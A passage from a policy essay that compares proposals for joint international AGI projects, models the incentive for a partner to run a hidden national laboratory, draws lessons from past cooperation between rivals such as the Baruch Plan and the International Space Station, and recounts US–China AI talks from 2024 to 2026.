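The arrangement's weakness for rival great powers is that the leader is certain to win. The leader never shares the final discovery, so the laggard gets a steady supply of useful technology but gives up the prize. China might accept that if it expected AGI to bring America mainly economic growth, but would be much less likely to if it expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. The model also leaves out China's option of attacking. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that small countries under a great power's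 nuclear protection can take risks that great powers would refuse.

### A coalition led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) recommends a project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built an international satellite network. The plan leaves China out of the founding group because the United States would probably refuse to admit it, though China could join later. It also leaves out Taiwan, partly to make China more likely to join. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the production of advanced chips.

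The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research anywhere else.

The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had agreed to stop training frontier models. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Each member's votes would be proportional to its equity, except that companies that bought shares would not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions about the AI's goals, its deployment and the release of its weights would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

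These rules give America's allies some control over the project and China very little. The United States could not release the weights unless at least five other founders agreed. But the nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just enough to outvote everyone else on any question. Countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it split equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China's free share would be about 0.9%. Even if China also bought all the shares on sale, it could not block a decision that all nine founders supported.

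| Design | Members | Ownership and gains | Votes | Control of the weights | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeek | The United States and China | Both fund it and receive a version of the same model | No rule proposed | Unclear for the base model | No provision |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | Members share the benefits equitably | No rule proposed | A single isolated site, or a few linked laboratories | No large training runs, and no advanced chips if they stay out |
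| Open global investment | Investors from any country | Shareholders receive the profits | Depend on the class of share | The company, under the host country's laws | Free to run their own programmes |
| Technology in return for restraint | One leader and one laggard | The laggard receives older discoveries | None | The leader | No provision |
| US-led coalition | Nine founders, with others able to join | The United States owns 52% | Follow equity, with two-thirds majorities for major decisions | Each founder holds an encrypted part | Benefits if they stop frontier training, no AI trade if they continue |

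### The hidden 20%

Suppose two countries each have 100 units of research effort a year, and each unit of effort produces one unit of progress. If both put everything into a joint venture, it makes 200 units of progress and both governments have all of it. If one country instead puts in 80 units and hides the other 20 in a secret laboratory at home, the venture makes 180 units and the laboratory makes another 20, and the laboratory can build on everything the venture has found. After a year the cheating country has 200 units of progress and its partner has 180.

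On its own, a secret laboratory with 20 units of effort would soon fall far behind a national programme with 100. The joint venture makes it dangerous by supplying the other 180 units of progress. Goldstein and Salib expect that nobody could secretly build a better model than the best laboratory in the world, but a secret laboratory would only have to improve what the joint one gives it.

If the cheat left after a year and both countries then worked alone, its partner would need 73 days to reach the point the cheat had reached when it left. After two years of cheating, the partner would need 146 days. A lead of a few months might not matter much while AI is improving slowly, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems were about to take over AI research.

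The cheat in this example gives up nothing to get its lead, because it would also have had 200 units if it had been honest. Cheating also loses nothing if the partner cheats, because a country then ends the year with 180 units whether it hides 20 or not. Any government that values being ahead will therefore cheat whatever it expects its partner to do, so trust would not solve the problem. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hide 20 units and end up with 180 instead of 200.

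A small, secret team would probably be less productive. If it were half as productive, the cheat would end the year with 190 units and its partner with 180. The cheat would have given up 10 units of progress for a 10-unit lead, which is attractive only to a government that cares more about its lead than its own progress. A venture can therefore discourage cheating by making secret work inefficient, for instance by bringing in most of the best researchers and chips. MAGIC's ban on large training runs would have this effect, while OpenSeek would rely on high pay and government money.

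The prospect of losing the venture also discourages cheating. If the partners split up after one is caught, each makes 100 units of progress the next year instead of 200. If a government values a unit of lead as much as a unit of progress, and its secret laboratory is fully productive, it gains 20 units by cheating and loses 100 if its partner finds out. A 20% chance of discovery is then enough to deter it. If it values a unit of lead five times as much as a unit of progress, even certain discovery would barely deter it. As in RAND's repeated game, the threat of ending the venture also weakens as AGI approaches.

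The partner could not learn much from the venture's results. Progress would fall by 10%, from 200 units to 180, and research is too uneven for that drop to prove anything. Missing chips and researchers would be better evidence, so the venture would still need inspections in both countries.

Stafford and Trager are less worried about small-scale cheating. They argue that cheating on a large scale would require hiring and purchases that others would notice, and that the chance to cheat a little might even persuade a wary laggard to join. This argument is more convincing for their own proposal than for a joint laboratory. Under their proposal the laggard receives only older discoveries, so its secret researchers would start from behind, whereas a partner in a joint laboratory could give its secret researchers the newest results. Sharing everything equally is the most reassuring arrangement if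 both partners are honest, but it also helps a dishonest partner the most.

Supporters of a joint venture can also point out that separate programmes may leave a wider gap than a venture in which one partner cheats. Suppose the United States can produce 100 units of progress a year and China 50. After one year of working separately, China is 50 units behind, which is a year of its own work. If they had worked together and the United States had hidden 20 units, China would be 20 units behind, or less than five months of its own work. The weaker country could therefore gain from a venture even with a dishonest partner, but if the countries were equal, the honest one would be safer working alone.

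### What happened when companies tried it

Rival companies often form joint ventures, partly to learn from each other. In *An empirical investigation of joint venture dynamics*, Nakamura, Shaver and Yeung (1996) studied ventures between American and Japanese firms and noted that partners exchange a lot of information through them. This exchange supports the idea that a venture lets each side observe the other, but it also gives the partners something to compete over.

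In a 1991 study of nine international alliances, the management scholar Gary Hamel found that some companies were much better than others at learning their partner's skills. As the faster learner came to need its partner less, it gained bargaining power. An alliance could also end because one company had learned what it came for, so a short alliance was not always a failure for both. A joint AI laboratory would similarly give each government a reason to send people who learn quickly and say little. If both did so, each would learn less about the other than the venture's supporters hope.

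In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996), Seung Ho Park and Michael Russo followed joint ventures in the electronics industry to find which features made failure more likely. Ventures whose partners competed with each other outside the agreement were significantly less likely to survive. The failure rate rose to a peak in the middle of a venture's life and then fell. If a joint AI project followed the same pattern, a few calm years at the start would be little evidence that it would last.

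People who had taken part in research ventures between car-industry companies gave a similar account. A study published by the National Academies examined why these ventures, which the American government had helped to fund, succeeded or failed. Trust and information sharing improved their chances. Success was less likely when the partners were direct competitors, when there were too many members, or when the members had never worked together. The partners in an American and Chinese AGI project would be direct competitors, and they would mostly have no experience of working together.

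National differences seem to matter less than rivalry in whether a joint venture lasts. *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation* (Park and Ungson, 1997) examined 186 joint ventures and found that cultural distance generally had no effect on whether they broke up. Ventures between American and Japanese companies even lasted longer than those between two American companies. But Japan was an American ally, so this doesn't show that a venture could survive hostility between its partners' governments.

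Events outside a venture can also destroy it. *Learning from Failure* followed two partners in an international venture that failed, and examined how outside shocks changed their views of whether the arrangement was efficient and fair. A crisis over Taiwan could destroy a joint AI project in the same way, even if everyone in the laboratory had behaved well.

Some of this evidence may make joint AI projects look worse than they would be. Companies rarely face a shared catastrophe if they fail to cooperate, so they have less reason than governments would to put up with a difficult partner. But companies also have courts to enforce their contracts, and they can end a venture without much danger. Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly* describes a common good outcome in which one partner buys the whole venture and the other leaves with a profit. A government could not leave an AGI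 project as safely, because selling its half would leave its rival with AGI.

### Leaks, vetoes and seizure

A joint project has to keep its work from outsiders while letting its members see enough to trust each other. Hausenloy and colleagues would put MAGIC in one of the most secure facilities in the world. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for revealing secrets. A Chinese scientist who worked in one group could tell Beijing little about the others, so each restriction that prevents leaks also reduces what a member learns from its own staff there.

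Even strict security might fail. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a large project can stay secret, although its secrets leaked to the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks an international laboratory would be even harder to protect, with staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. Leaks could also speed up work elsewhere. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same abilities from smaller models, anyone who stole the method could use it to make the largest models more powerful.

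Goldstein and Salib see leaks between the partners as an advantage, because each side's ideas would help the other. That is true of work inside the laboratory, but the same ideas would also reach any secret programme that either partner was running.

Disagreements are harder to settle in an equal partnership. If OpenSeek could train a new model only with both governments' consent, a deadlock would stop the work. That rule would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI, but a partner with a secret laboratory could refuse consent and continue its own work there. If training continued until both governments agreed to stop, a government that thought the model was dangerous could not stop it alone. The US-led coalition avoids most deadlocks by giving one member a majority, which gives the other members less protection.

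The country that hosts the project could also take it over once it had produced AGI. Bostrom would deter this by placing data centres in several countries, protecting investors through treaties and encouraging influential people to buy shares. He also suggests a shared off switch. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would shut down if too few signals arrived. If there were nine countries and the data centres needed four signals, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the project.

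Forethought proposes stronger protections for the founders. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could turn off the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model.

These measures would work best before a seizure. Encrypted weights are relatively easy to protect in storage, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model, and half of the data centres would be in the United States. If American officials copied the weights, turning off the original machines would not disable the copy. Officials could also try to disable the switches before seizing anything. The other founders might still deter a seizure if they could act quickly and were confident that the switches worked.

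A neutral location would avoid giving either rival physical control. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing but could not defend the site against either. Emery-Xu and colleagues think vulnerability could be useful, because a facility located where any major power could destroy it with a conventional attack would give each of them an off switch that nobody could hack. However, any member that lost faith in the project could also destroy everyone else's work.

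### The countries left outside

A joint venture can build trust among its members and still alarm countries outside it. OpenSeek would worry Russia, and perhaps India and Europe, because it would give the two strongest countries joint control of the best AI. The US-led coalition would leave out China, the country whose suspicion matters most.

American allies would have good reasons to welcome the coalition, because it would give them staff, votes and off switches in a project that the United States might otherwise run alone. But China would see several of its most capable rivals combine their money, researchers and chip industries to get further ahead. Forethought considers having members sell the most advanced chips only to the project. Very strong security would also stop China from stealing the models to reassure itself or catch up.

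Forethought wants a large lead so that the project can slow down when the work becomes dangerous. But a state that is far enough behind may attack, or may race even when the leader pauses, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The coalition would probably make China more suspicious than competition between companies does, because it would be a government project with a stated aim of building superintelligence first.

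Chinese organisations already object to arrangements of this kind. In a joint document reported by the state news agency Xinhua and quoted by CoinGeek, they oppose "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'" in AI, and call for every country to have an equal part in research and governance. Governments often use such language to protect their own interests, but a project in which China held 0.9% of the equity would fit their description of an exclusive circle.

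Forethought proposes that the coalition offer China cheap but restricted access to the AI, trade in AI products and a promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, as long as China stopped training frontier models. China could also buy more shares. Forethought acknowledges that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a project led by the United Nations to include China, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. It prefers the coalition because it thinks a UN project is less feasible and an American project with no foreign checks would be worse.

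That comparison is reasonable for Japan or Germany, which would gain real influence. It is weaker for China, because the coalition could be more powerful than an American project and China would have almost no say in either. China would also have to stop its own frontier training before it knew whether the founders would keep their promises.

The founders could give China an off switch, or part of the weights that the founders would need to decrypt the model. Either would reassure China more than a small share of the profits. But it would also let China stop the project whenever it liked, and if the United States would not accept China as a founder, it is unlikely to agree to that.

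## What past shared projects between rivals did to the risk of war

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them to an international authority if every other country agreed not to build any. No government has come closer to proposing what supporters of a joint ASI project want, and the offer failed within six months. Rivals later shared coal and steel, civilian nuclear technology, satellites and a space station, mostly with more success, but the partners risked much less in most of those projects.

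### The American offer of 1946

Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the committee that produced the first detailed plan for international control of atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe the plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and the other consultants who drafted the plan thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs in secret. They wanted a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and do all work with a military use, including research on weapons. Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the Authority.

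The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed, each country could seize the plants on its own territory, and none would start far ahead of the others. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present an American plan to the UN. Baruch made the plan tougher. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which might include atomic attack. Private companies would keep the mines. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep making bombs and give them up only at the end.

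Soviet officials had good reasons to dislike these terms. Inspections would have revealed the locations of Soviet mines and laboratories, which American bombers could then target. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected that any controlling body would "in reality" be American. Even Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, objected that Moscow had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

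In Kydd's terms, this first step could not build trust because an opportunist would have taken it too. A United States that secretly meant to keep its monopoly would gladly have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal on 19 June. It reversed the order: every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect and punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. American generals could not accept this, because their postwar army was too small to stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe without the bomb. Washington would also have had to disarm before it had much reason to believe that Moscow was not building a bomb, and Moscow was in fact building one.

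In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the other governments took this as a veto.

### Who was to blame

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the negotiations over the Baruch Plan. A 2025 RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concludes that Moscow rejected the proposal because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The historian Shane Maddock is harsher, arguing that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and reports that the lesson they draw for AI is that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

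Other historians emphasise Stalin's role. After Hiroshima he had committed fully to building a Soviet bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Even clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have led to a deal. They think a deal would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or rough equality between the two countries in both nuclear and conventional forces. They also warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

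This is the most convincing account, but fairer terms might still have been useful. If Stalin had refused a balanced offer, Washington would have learned something about his aims. Any cautious government might have refused Baruch's offer, so Stalin's refusal was weak evidence of aggression, though many Americans treated it as strong.

The talks probably increased suspicion on balance. By the middle of 1946 American officials had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda, while the Soviet side hoped to embarrass them and learn about their bomb programme. Both countries worked on weapons throughout. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

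The failure of the Baruch Plan also gave some Americans a pretext for war. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot wanted Washington to give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Several American generals also favoured a preventive attack. But the public was tired of war, and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea which targets to hit.

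American complacency also helped keep the peace. Many officials thought the Soviet Union was years from a bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that reliable information about its progress might have started a war. The inspections in Baruch's plan would have provided that information, along with a list of targets. An agreement that broke down after these inspections but before the United States gave up its bombs could therefore have been more dangerous than no agreement.

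### Coal and steel in Western Europe

France and Germany had fought three major wars in seventy years when French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed in May 1950 that they pool their coal and steel. The French feared that the mines and mills of the Ruhr would again arm Germany. West Germans resented Allied limits on their steel output and foreign control of the Ruhr, and wanted the same rules to apply to everyone.

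The European Coal and Steel Community began work in 1952 with six members. Companies kept their mines and mills, but an independent High Authority could demand information about prices and investment, fine companies that broke the rules, and set production quotas in a crisis. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, recalled in his memoirs that Schuman had stressed that shared oversight would give each country early warning of rearmament, which would show up first in the production of coal, iron and steel.

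Suspicion between France and West Germany fell, but slowly and unevenly. In August 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a European army that would have included German soldiers. Two years of pooling coal and steel had not made French legislators comfortable with a German army, even one under joint command. The two countries later settled their dispute over the Saar, a coal region on their border, and have never come close to war since.

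The Community probably helped keep peace between France and West Germany. It replaced one-sided controls, which Germans would have tried to escape, with rules that also bound France. But West Germany had no army until 1955, American and British troops were stationed there, and France and West Germany both feared the Soviet Union more than each other. They might have stayed at peace without the Community. The United States and China have no such common enemy, and neither has just defeated and occupied the other.

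### Atoms for Peace and the spread of the bomb

President Eisenhower made a smaller offer than Baruch's in a speech to the UN on 8 December 1953, when the Soviet Union also had the bomb. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recounts that he warned of surprise attack and of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. His proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, did not require either superpower to disarm. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for electricity, medicine and farming.

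Moscow hesitated, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, pointed out in 1954 that power reactors also make material for bombs. The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the negotiations, and the IAEA opened in 1957. It never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, and it did little to ease tension between the superpowers, which came close to nuclear war over Cuba five years later.

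The United States and the Soviet Union had more success in restraining other countries. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a "tacit partnership" between them that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. Of those eight, only China and Israel had it by then. India tested one in 1974, and South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany never built any.

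The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up weapons, and it is Stafford and Trager's main historical example of trading technology for restraint. They think the offer mattered in Egypt and Ukraine. They also note that about 40 countries could have built nuclear weapons and nine did. But many of the other 31 or so had American or Soviet protection, or had no enemy threatening enough to justify building a bomb.

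Civilian nuclear help may have spread nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a wider pattern in more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk, which was greatest when the recipient faced a security threat.

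Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire the bomb than those without. A power programme makes it easier to build weapons, but it also attracts foreign scrutiny and gives a country more to lose from sanctions.

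The two studies measure different things, since many countries signed agreements without ever building a power station. Another objection to Fuhrmann's result is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a reactor. Still, his finding about threatened countries is a warning for any exchange of AI technology between rivals, because rivals by definition feel threatened.

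### Satellites and space stations

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought takes as a model for a US-led AGI project, was a partnership between allies rather than rivals. When it started in 1964, Western European governments feared an American monopoly on satellite communications, and the United States did not want to give away its lead. They agreed to allocate votes by investment, which gave the American member about 61% of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

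Intelsat therefore provides little evidence of how rivals behave inside a joint project, but it did help the superpowers communicate. In 1971 they agreed to move their emergency hotline to satellites, with one circuit through Intelsat and another through the Soviet Molniya system. Each side could check that its messages got through without relying only on the other's equipment.

China joined Intelsat in 1977, and its membership later contributed to a quarrel with Washington. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an Intelsat satellite crashed just after launch. American engineers helped review the accident without the necessary government licence. Congressional investigators concluded that such help could improve Chinese missiles, and Congress moved satellites back under strict arms-export rules. The commercial project had made the American government more suspicious, even though both sides wanted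 the rocket to work.

Apollo–Soyuz was a direct partnership between the superpowers. In 1972, during the period of easier relations called détente, Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin agreed to dock an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit. Each country worried that the other would learn its secrets, and American engineers doubted that Soviet spacecraft were safe. The Soviet side explained a recent accident that had killed three cosmonauts, and the teams trained at each other's sites. They also designed a docking system with matching halves, so neither spacecraft had to take the passive role.

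The Apollo-Soyuz docking went well in July 1975, and the crews and engineers came to trust each other, but their governments did not. Plans for another joint mission faded, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States let its space agreement with Moscow lapse in 1982. In 1983, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise might be cover for a nuclear attack.

The International Space Station is a stronger test because the partners have depended on each other for decades. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly because it feared that unemployed Russian rocket engineers would sell their skills to countries such as Iran. Russia brought long experience with space stations and got money it badly needed. The Russian part of the station usually keeps it in orbit, and the American part supplies much of the electricity, so neither country could easily run it alone.

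When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but kept operating the International Space Station with Russia. It also kept buying seats on Russian spacecraft, then the only way to get its astronauts there. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the head of the Russian space agency threatened to withdraw from the station. He lost his job that July, on the same day the two agencies agreed to keep flying each other's crews.

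The International Space Station's survival shows that mutual dependence can hold a project together during a war in which one partner arms the other's enemy. But the partnership did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine in 2014 or 2022. It also did not stop Russia from endangering the station in November 2021, when Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a weapons test and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter.

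The partners also reduced their dependence on each other when they could. American companies began carrying astronauts in 2020, and in 2022 an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit, a job Russia had mostly done. China never took part. Since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, and China has built its own station.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

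American help with Soviet nuclear safety required much less trust. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, and American officials described the idea openly, partly hoping that the Soviets would copy it. They feared that a rogue officer or a thief might set off a Soviet bomb, and a Soviet lock would make Americans safer from that whatever the Soviet leadership intended.

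Explaining the basic idea revealed little, but later locks were more complicated. Hatz summarises a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, who compared American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, including the cases where it failed. Ding found that complex safety technology is hard to transfer without close technical work and considerable trust, because each side may have to expose sensitive details of its weapons. American officials considered sharing locks with China in the 1990s and decided against it.

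Nobody knows how many accidents the locks prevented, and the locks could not have stopped a war that leaders wanted. They are a good precedent for giving a rival safety techniques that do not make its AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) doubts that such techniques are easy to separate from capabilities and, like Bucknall and colleagues, considers shared protocols safer. It also argues that regular contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, so governments should start this contact before an emergency.

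### Do shared institutions prevent conflict?

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so political scientists have also compared large numbers of countries. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (1998), by Bruce Russett, John Oneal and David Davis, examined pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power, from 1950 to 1985. Pairs that belonged to more of the same international organisations had fewer militarised disputes, even after the researchers accounted for democracy, trade, alliances and relative power.

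A militarised dispute can be anything from a threat to a full war, and most never become wars. The study also counted every shared organisation equally, so a fisheries commission was given the same weight as a military alliance.

In *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), Charles Boehmer, Erik Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom separated intergovernmental organisations by type. They argued that an organisation can prevent conflict only if it can reveal useful information or influence its members' bargaining. In their analysis, organisations with security responsibilities and well-developed institutions were associated with fewer disputes. This association was much weaker for loose organisations, and disagreement among members also weakened it.

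This suggests that a joint AI project's rules and powers would matter more than a shared name or building. It also suggests that a US–China project would be difficult, because it would need strong institutions and its members would start out disagreeing about a great deal. Jon Pevehouse and Russett later found that organisations made up mostly of democracies were most clearly linked to peace, and a US–China project would not fit that description.

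### Why cooperation may be the result of peace

Countries often start shared projects because their relations have already improved, so the projects can wrongly appear to have brought peace.

Suppose joint projects have no effect on the risk of a serious clash between rivals. Of 200 pairs of rivals, 100 have improving relations and a 5% chance of a clash over the next decade, while the other 100 have worsening relations and a 25% chance. If 60 of the improving pairs start a joint project and only 10 of the worsening pairs do, the clash rate will be about 8% for pairs with projects and 19% for pairs without. Joint projects would seem to cut the risk by more than half, only because pairs with improving relations were more likely to start them.

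In most of these cases, the rivalry had eased or ended before the shared project began. France and West Germany pooled their steel after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union entered the IAEA talks after Stalin's death, Apollo–Soyuz came out of détente, and Russia joined the space station after the Soviet Union collapsed. Only the Baruch Plan was proposed while relations were clearly getting worse, and it failed.

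Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China also followed changes in their political relations. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) dates the start of scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s, and says that cooperation on nuclear science and safety followed soon after. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit. NTI helped to run a meeting of non-government experts at the centre in July 2026.

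Statistical controls reduce this problem but cannot remove it. Researchers can control for trade and alliances, but they have no good measure of whether two leaders have privately decided to get along. Russett and his co-authors also found that peaceful countries were more likely to join organisations together, so peace and shared membership probably each make the other more likely.

Shared projects that continue after relations worsen are better evidence of what cooperation between rivals can do. The International Space Station began when Russia and the United States were on good terms and continued when relations were very bad, which shows that a joint project can survive such a change. But it did not make Russian and American leaders less suspicious of each other elsewhere. The European Coal and Steel Community may have done more because it dealt with what its members feared, the industry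 behind German rearmament, and let France keep monitoring that industry.

Failed attempts at cooperation are also less likely to be remembered. Historians remember the Baruch Plan because it concerned the atomic bomb, but few people study joint projects that officials discussed and dropped because they did not trust the other side. A list of famous shared projects therefore makes cooperation look easier than it is.

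### What carries over to ASI

The argument over who moves first would probably return. The country ahead in AI would want to see its rival's laboratories before it stopped its own work, while the rival would want the leader to stop first. Zaidi and Dafoe think it is fundamentally hard to order the steps so that neither side gains an advantage, especially when the countries disagree about how strong each one is, as they probably would over AI.

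Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that extra warheads add little security once a country can retaliate after any attack. According to the RAND study that Hatz describes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. If ASI could disarm a rival, countries could not wait until both had it to make a deal, the way the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

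This also makes it harder to copy the treaty's bargain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an AI system's value depends on how capable it is. A few old bombs can make a weaker country feel fairly safe, but an old AI model might not protect it from ASI.

The politics of 1946 were also unusual. Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, and people who had just lived through a world war were willing to consider radical ideas. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the dangers of AI are more theoretical and may not be demonstrated as clearly before governments have to decide. Governments also controlled early nuclear research, which had little commercial value, whereas companies lead AI research today. A joint project would have to take over or restrict an industry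 that investors have staked enormous sums on.

Some conditions favour cooperation more now than in 1946. The American and Soviet governments then knew little about each other and had incompatible economic systems, while the United States and China now trade heavily and their scientists read each other's papers. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that relations between today's great powers are much less of a zero-sum contest. That is reasonable for most dealings between the two countries, but less so for ASI if either expects the winner to dominate the loser.

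AI can also resemble nuclear technology in the resources needed to build it. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that nuclear-style international control may suit AI that poses serious risks, needs substantial resources and relies on physical assets that governments can monitor. Large data centres are assets of this kind, as long as dangerous systems still need them.

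The successful projects were also safer to join because they relied on physical assets that a departing partner could not take. If France had left the coal and steel community, the Ruhr would have stayed in Germany, and Russia could not take the American solar panels if it left the space station. But a partner that left an ASI project could take a copy of the model.

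## How suspicion has shaped the US–China talks on AI

American and Chinese officials discussed the dangers of AI several times between May 2024 and November 2026, but neither side announced a limit that the other could check. Suspicion narrowed what they could discuss. So far, the talks have produced broad promises about human control and an emergency line with no published rules.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

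The two governments held their first official meeting on AI on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials had told reporters beforehand that controls on technology exports were not up for negotiation. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting, held in Geneva, produced no joint statement. On the same day, President Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars.

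Biden and Xi Jinping got further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They gave up little by agreeing, since neither country was known to want AI to make that decision. Neither could check the other's compliance, and the statement did not cover AI that warns of an attack or recommends a response, which could affect the outcome almost as much. Having both leaders on record was still useful. Two weeks later the United States restricted exports of advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in electronics.

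Official talks then lapsed, but unofficial ones continued. *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, describes a November 2025 meeting of more than 30 people in Dubai. Participants worked through specific scenarios, discussed how to rank AI risks, and compared what each side means by "loss of control".

### The agreement to resume, May 2026

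Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026).

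Terrorists and criminals are a convenient subject for rivals to discuss, because each government wants the other to keep dangerous models away from such people, whatever its other suspicions. The subject was also topical because Anthropic had restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April over its hacking ability. Geopolitechs had asked whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue.

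In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent also said the United States could hold the talks because "we are in the lead". He may have been reassuring Americans who thought the talks were a concession. But a Chinese official could conclude that Washington would lose interest in safety talks if China caught up, or that it saw the talks as a way to preserve its lead.

The summit's main economic results avoided the dispute over technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the new Board of Trade was meant for "non-sensitive goods", which left advanced chips, AI and export controls "outside the room". But relations had been improving before the cooperation, as US–Soviet relations had before Apollo–Soyuz. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* mentions that the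 United States had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and that China had suspended its controls on rare earths until November.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

It took four months to arrange the first session. Quartz (2026) reported over the summer that Bessent would lead the American side, while China was still deciding which ministries to send.

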